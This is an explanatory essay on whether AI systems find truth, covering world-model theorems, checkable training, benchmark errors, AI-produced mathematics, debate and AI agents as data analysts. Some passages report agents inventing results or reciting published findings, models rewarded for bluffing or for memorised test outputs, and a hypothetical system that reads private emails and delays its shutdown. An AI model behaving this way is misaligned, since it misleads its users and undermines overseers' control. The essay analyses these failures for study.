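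An imperfect agent may choose the wrong button when the chances are close. With δ = 0.1, it can do so only if the worse bet has at least a 47% chance of success. In this example neither choice is that close, so the agent must switch at the same point as the best agent. As δ grows, the agent can make more mistakes and the observer learns less from each choice.

Real agents don't meet a guarantee like this for every goal, so Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on agents that violated the guarantee. They built a random environment with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. But the estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, and the average error fell at about the rate the theorem suggests. This is encouraging, although a 20-state environment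 is much simpler than a kitchen.

Short-sighted agents need much less knowledge. An agent that only tries to make the bell ring at the next step has to know only that pulling the lever works better than leaving it alone. It would behave the same way whether pulling worked 90% of the time or 51%, as long as doing nothing worked less often. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at next-step goals while its behaviour reveals nothing about how large these probabilities are.

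### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent can avoid learning by randomising. If it tosses a coin to choose between the red and green buttons, it will succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about the bell. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than one half. The agent must then favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough, so an observer can still work out the probability, though less precisely. For an even chance, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, his limit on the error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise. He also showed that goals with only two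 alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities from agents that don't randomise, whereas the original proof used goals with an enormous number of alternatives.

Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually visit every state and make the required attempts. Its only informed decision is its first, which bet to take, and it might succeed without noticing that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if goals rewarded speed.

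Cifuentes's theorem also depends on the agent's goals referring to the real state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing what causes the observations. This matters for systems that people train on their own judgements. An agent whose goal is to make a camera show a diamond has to understand what affects the picture, and one whose goal is a high rating has to understand what affects the rater. Knowing where the diamond is may help with both goals, but the theorem does not guarantee that either agent will know.

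### Why the implication runs one way

Like the power-seeking theorems, these theorems assume an agent that already pursues goals, so they can't show that knowledge produces goals. A printed table of every transition probability in an environment would be a perfect world model, but it would pursue no goals. The theorems also don't support Soares's claim that an agent's goals may differ from the ones people intended, because their agent pursues whatever goal it is given and switches when given another, like the model that passes Christiano's test.

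The claim that a highly capable AI must work out the truth for itself has more support. An agent's success depends on what its actions do, whatever its trainers believe. If the trainers are wrong about the effects of an action that matters to many of the agent's goals, an agent that shares their mistake will perform worse. So an agent that can reach a wide range of deep goals about the real state of its environment must track the truth about the effects of its actions independently of its trainers' beliefs.

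Many truths are not about the effects of actions. An agent could reach every goal in its environment without knowing when a medieval battle took place, if the results of its actions never depended on the date. Even questions about the effects of actions may not fit the theorem's assumptions. The theorem could cover the chance that an alloy cracks, because a laboratory can repeat the test, but nobody can return an economy to its earlier state and raise the minimum wage again.

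Richens and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour contains the information in its world model. They also don't claim that the agent uses that model to plan, or say what it knows in any deeper sense. The agent might still give a false answer when someone asks about the alloy, as a flattering chatbot does, or be unable to answer at all. In principle the observer could learn the answer from the agent's choices instead, but would have to give it a long series of artificial goals for each probability.

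The theorem also limits how capable an agent can be. If nobody can learn to predict what actions will do, no agent can guarantee success at long tasks, however strongly it pursues them. It would have to keep learning as it acted, and could learn only as fast as its environment allowed.

### From a world model to an agent

A short program can turn a good world model into an agent, just as a programmer could turn Karnofsky's tool into one. The program uses the model to find which available action is most likely to lead to the goal, takes that action, observes the result and repeats. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without collecting more data.

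In some systems even less separates the two. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats choosing actions and predicting their results as two parts of one prediction problem. If h is what has happened so far, a is the next action and o is what follows, then

$$p(a, o \mid h) = p(a \mid h)\;p(o \mid h, a)$$

The factor p(a | h) predicts the next action, so it can serve as a policy. The factor p(o | h, a) predicts the result of the action, so it is a world model. As Zhu notes, text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened afterwards, so training a language model to predict the next word can teach it something about both.

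Suppose a model has learned from old records that people pulled a lever half the time, and that a bell rang after 6/7 of the pulls and 3/7 of the times they didn't pull it. Given that the bell rang, the model can use Bayes' rule to predict a 2/3 chance that the person had pulled the lever. This prediction is about the past. But if a program has the model assume before each turn that the bell will ring, and then carries out the action the model predicts is most likely, it will pull the lever every time. The program has turned the model into an agent that rings bells without changing what the model knows.

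Longer tasks need more than this. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 9.8 million sequences of 10 steps and about 95 trillion of 20. Finding good sequences without checking them all takes considerable ability in itself. A planner will also tend to select plans that look good because the world model is wrong about them. A predictor that is accurate enough for ordinary forecasts may therefore be unreliable when a planner uses it to search for the best possible result.

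Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that the link between knowledge and agency starts earlier, while the system is still learning. An agent acts on an expectation, compares it with what happens and learns from the difference. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go entirely this way, without any human games. Chai and Railton also argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together in nature, because animals needed to solve the problems of survival by acting.

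This is a good reason to expect developers to let AI systems learn by acting. It is weaker evidence that the systems will acquire final goals of their own, because animals evolved without a user who could give them goals. In the July 2026 update of their paper, Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of AI agents' goals. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there.

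## 2023 to 2026: finding truth where answers can be checked

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent good at long tasks must know what its actions do. They did not explain how a system that learned from people could come to know more than they do. Such a system might pool what many people say, notice where they contradict each other, or draw conclusions that none of them drew. It might also test an answer by proof, running code or experiment.

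### Pooling many sources

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k}=0.309+0.360+0.168\approx 0.84$$

A system that reports the majority view will be right 84% of the time, more often than anyone it learned from. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the system will be right 32% of the time, less often than any of them. Adding people strengthens both effects. With 101 people, the majority is almost always right in the first case and right about 2% of the time in the second.

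Shared errors reduce or remove the gain. If all five people look up the answer in the same almanac, the majority is right exactly as often as the almanac. Suppose instead that all five give the same popular wrong answer on 20% of questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 79% of the time. Adding more people who share these mistakes could never raise this above 80%.

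In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that pooling can happen inside a single model. They trained small networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games, using only players up to a certain rating. Two networks, trained with limits of 1000 and 1300, both reached ratings of around 1500.

The gain came from a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. Suppose half of the players find the good move in some position, 30% make one blunder and 20% make another. At temperature 1, the model copies those percentages and blunders half the time. Lowering the temperature makes it choose the most popular move more often, and near zero it plays that move every time, as if the players had taken a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that imitates its sources perfectly at temperature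 1 cannot, on average, beat the best of them.

Voting works even better when sources know different things. Suppose questions come equally from five fields and each has ten possible answers. Five experts each know one field perfectly and guess at random in the others, so each is right only 28% of the time. But on any question, the right answer gets 28% of the experts' votes on average, and each wrong answer gets 8%. A model that had learned these percentages and always gave the most popular answer would never be wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the mistakes can't be spread across several.

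A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too similar for voting to help much. They also say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Sutskever was right that a model can surpass the people it imitates, but the networks that did so in this experiment did it by removing those people's mistakes.

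### Contradictions and consequences

If a handbook gives an alloy's melting point as 1,400 degrees and a foundry reports pouring it at 1,300, at least one of them is wrong. The contradiction shows where to look for more evidence, though not which claim is wrong. Agreement proves less because, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, a perfectly consistent set of opinions can still be false.

Combining sources can also produce something new. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes, described unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and Swanson inferred from their work that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. A language model that has read both sets of papers could make the same kind of inference.

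But small chances of error add up over a long argument, as they do over a long text. A system that reasons far beyond its sources therefore needs a way to catch its own errors.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In one common version of outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a bug with tests that a correct fix will pass. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning. The program gives an attempt 1 point if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The developer then adjusts the model to make attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The adjusted model then tries more problems.

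Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer needs to know how to recognise a solution but not how to find one. However, a checker that looks only at the final answer will also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

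A model trained against a checker no longer depends on what most people believe, but it does depend on whoever wrote the checks. If the checks are wrong, it learns wrong answers. Suppose the answer key lists 41 when the right answer is 42. If 15 attempts give 42 and one gives 41, the wrong attempt gets +0.94 and each right one gets −0.06. Training then strengthens whatever mistake led to 41. A few scattered errors in the key may do little harm, because a mistake that matches one of them probably won't match the next. Systematic errors are worse. If the tests for a program always use the same three inputs, a program that has stored the three expected outputs will score as well as one that does the calculation.

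### Wrong answer keys in 2026

Errors of this kind turned out to be common in the tests that researchers use to compare models. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems needed correcting or removing, so a system that solved everything could have lost up to 38% of the marks there.

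AI therefore helped to expose the errors, but this became possible only when models got good, because a weak model's disagreement with the key is little evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose a third of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model that is right 2% of the time disagrees with one of them, the chance that the key's answer is wrong is still only about 34%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance is about 83%, provided that the model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the key.

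Models' failures also helped people find errors. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software and tests check the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. People had to examine the tests because a model's failure doesn't show whether the model or the test is at fault.

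When Epoch AI first tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, on FrontierMath, each solved less than 2% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected top tier, and then the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it was so easy for the best models that it could no longer distinguish between them.

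A newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, has no answer key. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Systems must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### New mathematics

Several results from 2026 are strong evidence that a system can find mathematical truths that its sources did not contain. In May, one of OpenAI's models disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results in August, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each came with a proof that a machine can check. Disproving a conjecture is especially good evidence of independence, since a model that repeated what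 mathematicians expected would have supported the conjecture.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof concludes that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to write and check it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards a prize for the problem, said that it had "apparently" been solved but that the proof still needed examination.

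OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean.

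Human readers will have to check the rest, which will take time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and one formally verified. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

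Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 372 groups of related results. How the model handled the other problems matters a great deal for the truth claim. A model that reported failure on them would be much more trustworthy than one that wrote thousands of convincing but false proofs, even if both produced the same 722 manuscripts.

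Some mathematicians also question how independent these discoveries were. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denied this, but said in a statement quoted by Willison that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If some of a proof's ideas came from unpublished human work, the proof can still be valid, but it is weaker evidence that a model can make such discoveries without help.

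### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a hidden mistake such as OpenAI's sign error. But people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version. In one lemma, or intermediate result, the estimate in the written proof is stronger than the one proved in Lean, so the Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

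The gap between a proof and its announcement can be larger. In October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another prize problem by proving the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. After the Lean code came out, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves existence only in a weak sense that the official problem description explicitly excludes. If he is right, the computer correctly checked a theorem that does not establish what OpenAI claimed in its press release. The full 1,147-page manuscript followed, but according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, assessments of its claims about more complicated theories were still highly incomplete.

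In December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed a *New Scientist* report that one of OpenAI's proofs also settles a harder problem about the complexity of computer circuits. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed this after publication.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

Training a model against a perfect answer key can still teach it to bluff. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can reliably answer 60. On the other 40, one model answers "I don't know" while the other guesses and gets 4 right. If the test counts only correct answers, the guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it gave 36 false answers.

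Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination (stating plausible falsehoods) starts in pretraining, because a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some of each. Later training and testing could teach models to admit uncertainty, but they continue to hallucinate because most tests give no credit for admitting it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the most widely cited tests that give no such credit, including SWE-bench.

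The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change how existing tests are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\quad\text{that is}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Any guess is worth making if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

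Some errors will remain under any scoring rule. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable truth on every possible input. Like Sterkenburg's proof about computable predictors, this proof shows that blind spots must exist, but not that they are common. A model can also decline to answer, unless its training has taught it not to.

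### Forecasts

People can check a forecast by waiting for the event, and a suitable score can reward the forecaster for giving honest probabilities. The Brier score takes the stated probability q, subtracts 1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has an expected score of 0.21. Another might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and be right about both probabilities. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has an expected score of 0.09, because those forecasts change with the weather.

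Forecasting tournaments are also a good test of independence, because a model can't have read the answer to a question about next month. *ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) found that expert forecasters beat the best language models of the time. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the result is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Debate as a substitute for checking

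Some answers are too hard for people to check directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a less capable judge. They hoped that each debater would expose the other's mistakes, and that judging the argument would be easier than answering the question.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the first encouraging tests with language models, from 2024. Researchers at Anthropic had two models read a passage from a science fiction story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge was another language model that could not read the whole passage. When the debaters had been trained to be persuasive, the judge chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. A team at Google DeepMind also found gains on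 a wider range of tasks, including college-level mathematics and science. Researchers at New York University found that training debaters to win helped non-expert judges further.

A 2022 study had found that arguments written by language models didn't help people with a difficult multiple-choice test. Judges also have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. Anthropic's researchers found signs that longer arguments swayed AI judges even when they were less persuasive, and Zachary Kenton, who co-led the DeepMind study, said it could matter which debater spoke last.

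In Anthropic's experiment, the debaters' advantage was that they had read the passage. Irving points out that in other tasks the advantage might be better reasoning, which may be harder for a judge to follow. Debate also can't supply evidence that both sides lack. Two copies of a model that learned a false melting point from a handbook might argue at length about an alloy without either challenging the figure.

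### Discoveries that no program can check

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on research that has no answer key. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the researchers' judgement is less decisive than a proof, but the contrast with mathematics suggests that models are weaker where success depends partly on judging what would count as a good answer.

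Biology lies somewhere in between. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for one of these enzymes, somewhat like the pattern that led scientists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

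Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had already found the same thing. He first noticed the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his work to Claude, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. If Mestre is right about who found it first, the pattern could still be real, but the discovery would be weaker evidence of what Claude can do without human sources.

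Nobody has yet shown what the enzymes do. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises one biologist's comment, reported by *MIT Technology Review*, that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part. Agents can find a pattern in existing data, but learning its function will probably require experiments.

### When observation leaves the cause undecided

Suppose a railway's records show that 5% of its coated brackets crack in winter, compared with 15% of the uncoated ones. Every coated bracket came from furnace B and every uncoated one from furnace A, so the coating may prevent cracks, or furnace B may make better metal. The furnace is a confounder, a factor that varies with the supposed cause and could itself explain the difference.

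Both explanations predict exactly the same records, so by Bayes' rule no number of records can change the explanations' relative probability. A system that starts by assigning the two explanations equal probability will still do so after reading the records of a million brackets.

An engineer could settle the matter by coating 100 randomly chosen brackets from furnace A. About 5 should crack if the coating works, and about 15 if the furnace is responsible. Suppose 5 crack. This result is about 160 times more likely if the coating works, so if the two explanations were equally likely before the test, the odds are now about 160 to 1 in favor of the coating.

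Observation is sometimes enough. If a clerk had once sent out a batch of uncoated brackets from furnace B, the records would contain the missing comparison. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but they have learned a great deal about them. But when the records lack the right comparison, even a more intelligent reader can't find it there. That reader would have to bring in other knowledge, such as how coatings affect metal, which may itself rest on earlier experiments.

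### Who performs the experiment

Someone has to coat the brackets, but it needn't be the system that proposed the test. A program could calculate how well each possible test would separate the two explanations. It would find that coating more brackets from furnace B wouldn't help, while coating some from furnace A should settle the question. It could then recommend the furnace A test and stop. The calculation doesn't require the program to prefer either result or to care whether anyone runs the test.

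If the railway connected the program to a robot that applied the coating, the program could run the test itself. If the sprayer jammed, the program would have to clear it or find another. Like the automated laboratory with the broken freezer, it would be pursuing a goal from its owner's request.

A system that sought information for its own ends would go further. If it had a lasting goal of making accurate predictions, it might read the managers' private emails to help it predict what the railway would buy next. It might also try to delay being switched off until the results came in. This applies Omohundro's argument about resources to information. A system can find out why the brackets crack without doing any of this.

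The distinction between recommending a test and running one is less clear when an AI has tools for mathematics, because running code is a kind of experiment. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests, models can write and run programs, but each run is limited to 30 seconds. A model can therefore try out ideas and learn from the results without being able to do much else.

In biology, people still do the physical work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that human scientists perform all of its lab work. But The Insider reports that Anthropic is also studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement. That would remove the delay while a scientist carries out each test, and Gwern expected this kind of saving to push developers towards agents. It would also remove the scientist's chance to object before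 a test is run. An engineer can see that coating 100 brackets is harmless without knowing why brackets crack, but judging a proposal to make a new enzyme may take as much expertise as the research itself.

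## 2023 to 2026: social questions on which the facts are contested

On most social questions, an AI system has to work from records of what people happened to do. An engineer who suspects a confounder can coat 100 brackets and see how many crack, but an economist can rarely run a similar experiment, because no government lets researchers choose at random which cities must raise their minimum wage.

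### Why economists still disagree about the minimum wage

In the best-known study, David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25. Average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time jobs, rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. If employment in the New Jersey restaurants would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, the higher wage added about 2.8 jobs to each.

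The comparison could be confounded, since something else may have hurt restaurants in Pennsylvania that year. David Neumark and William Wascher (2000) collected payroll records from restaurants in both states and found that employment had fallen in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with government data that showed little effect either way. Other economists later compared hundreds of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders and found no clear job losses. Neumark and his colleagues objected that a county's neighbour isn't always the best comparison.

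Larger samples haven't ended the dispute. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues (2019) examined 138 state-level minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016 and found that the number of low-wage jobs stayed about the same over the five years after an increase. Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022) reviewed the American research and found that about 79% of the estimated effects on employment were negative.

Both sides could be right about different places. An employer with few competitors can pay workers less than they are worth to it, and a modest minimum wage can then raise pay without making anyone too expensive to employ. José Azar and colleagues found that minimum wage increases reduced employment less, or even raised it, where a few employers dominated hiring. A result from one state may therefore not hold in another, or for a much larger increase in the same state.

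Economists also count different things. After Seattle's minimum wage rose to as much as $13 in 2016, a team at the University of Washington found that low-wage workers kept their jobs but worked fewer hours, and that businesses hired fewer new workers. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that pay in restaurants rose with no significant loss of jobs. Whether "employment" fell depends partly on whether it includes hours worked and people who were never hired.

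Journals may also have published a biased selection of results. Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley (2009) collected 1,474 estimates from 64 American studies. Without selection, the imprecise estimates should have scattered on both sides of the true effect. Instead they leaned heavily towards job losses, while the most precise estimates clustered near zero. After correcting for selection, Doucouliagos and Stanley found little or no effect. A count like Neumark and Shirley's could exaggerate job losses if editors still prefer papers that find them, or understate losses if editors now prefer the surprising result.

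Finally, people mix the factual question with the question of what to do. In 2019 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour by 2025 would raise the pay of 17 million workers and lift 1.3 million people out of poverty. Its central estimate was that 1.3 million workers would lose their jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the number would be between about zero and 3.7 million. Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about the policy. Their opinion of the policy might also affect how much proof of job losses they demand.

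### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency in that direction and nine did not. Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card, relative to those of light-skinned players, ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences in their estimates.

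In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argued that the teams' results varied because they had interpreted the question differently, and that the range becomes narrow once someone specifies exactly what to estimate. But specifying the question doesn't supply missing evidence. The organisers themselves pointed out that the data could show a correlation between skin tone and red cards but could not identify the cause.

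Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study on a more political question. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, they gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team submitted a plan before running its analysis, and every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody gained by finding something striking.

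The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models, no two of them identical. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive one, and the rest no clear effect. The teams drew 89 conclusions. In 54 they rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they judged that these data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 features of the analyses and the teams, but these left about 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

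Engzell (2023) replied in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data included six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing, and at least two of immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair, because a vague question causes some of the disagreement and people usually ask vague questions.

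Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' attitudes to immigration and their results. But Breznau, one of the original organisers, and the economist George Borjas re-examined the same experiment and reached a different conclusion in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). Their working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams that favoured immigration estimated that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it estimated more negative ones. Other participants also gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views. A critic argues in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* that this analysis is faulty and shows no such bias.

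### AI agents as analysts

If the teams' results differed because people make mistakes or have political views, we might expect a capable AI to do better. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving AI agents the same kind of task.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. In early trials, some agents had invented their results, and others had relied on human sources, reciting the published finding about referees instead of analysing the data. Results still varied widely among the runs that passed, and on a question about television news and political opinions, even the direction of the effect differed.

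The instructions also affected the results. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were openly invited to search for an analysis that would support it. The share of agents that found support differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

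Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could be enough to change an agent's analysis. They gave agents the immigration data and a short paragraph describing either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration view, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, then diverged. One anti-immigration agent saw a negative link between immigration and support for welfare and took it as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent saw almost the same result, suspected a confounder and added more controls.

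The final gap between the groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views, although that comparison relies on the disputed finding about the human teams. Miao and colleagues got a stronger result when they shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes and the correct answer was "no effect". The agents' conclusions still differed according to the beliefs in their prompts.

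Reviewing the reports did not expose the problem. A reviewer who sees one reasonable analysis can't tell that its author tried 99 others first. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 reports, and for 31 of them at least two of the three found no major error.

Agents also disagree when no one assigns them beliefs. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the American stock market. When the agents tested whether trading volume had grown, the choice between measuring it in dollars and measuring it in shares accounted for 95% of the variation in their answers. Written reviews by other AIs left the spread of answers almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but Gao and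 Xiao attribute most of this to imitation, and agreement produced by imitation is weak evidence that an answer is true.

These experiments used models that newer ones have surpassed, and better models would make fewer outright errors. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), even one model with fixed settings gave different analyses from run to run, and more reliable models might reduce that variation. But greater ability wouldn't show whether "volume" means dollars or shares. If every model chose dollars, they would agree, but their conclusion would still depend on that choice.

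### What Bayes' rule allows

Even an analyst who makes no mistakes can be only as certain as the evidence allows. With independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{initial odds}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H)}\times\cdots$$

Each fraction compares how strongly the hypothesis and its denial predict a result. Suppose ten independent studies each favour the claim that a wage increase reduces employment, but only by 1.1 to 1, because confounding could easily have produced the same results. Together they multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Someone who started with even odds should then give the claim a probability of 72%. Three experiments that each favoured it by 20 to 1 would move even odds to 8,000 to 1.

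Matching the three experiments would take 95 of the weak studies, all independent of one another. If the ten studies all used the same flawed survey, together they might provide little more evidence than one study, which would raise the probability from 50% to about 52%.

A more intelligent reader can do this calculation faster, but thinking harder can't turn 1.1 into 20 when both explanations predict the data almost equally well. If 1.1 is correct, a system that reported 99% certainty in cases like this would be right only about 72% of the time. We would expect a system that tracks the truth well to sound less certain about the minimum wage than many commentators do.

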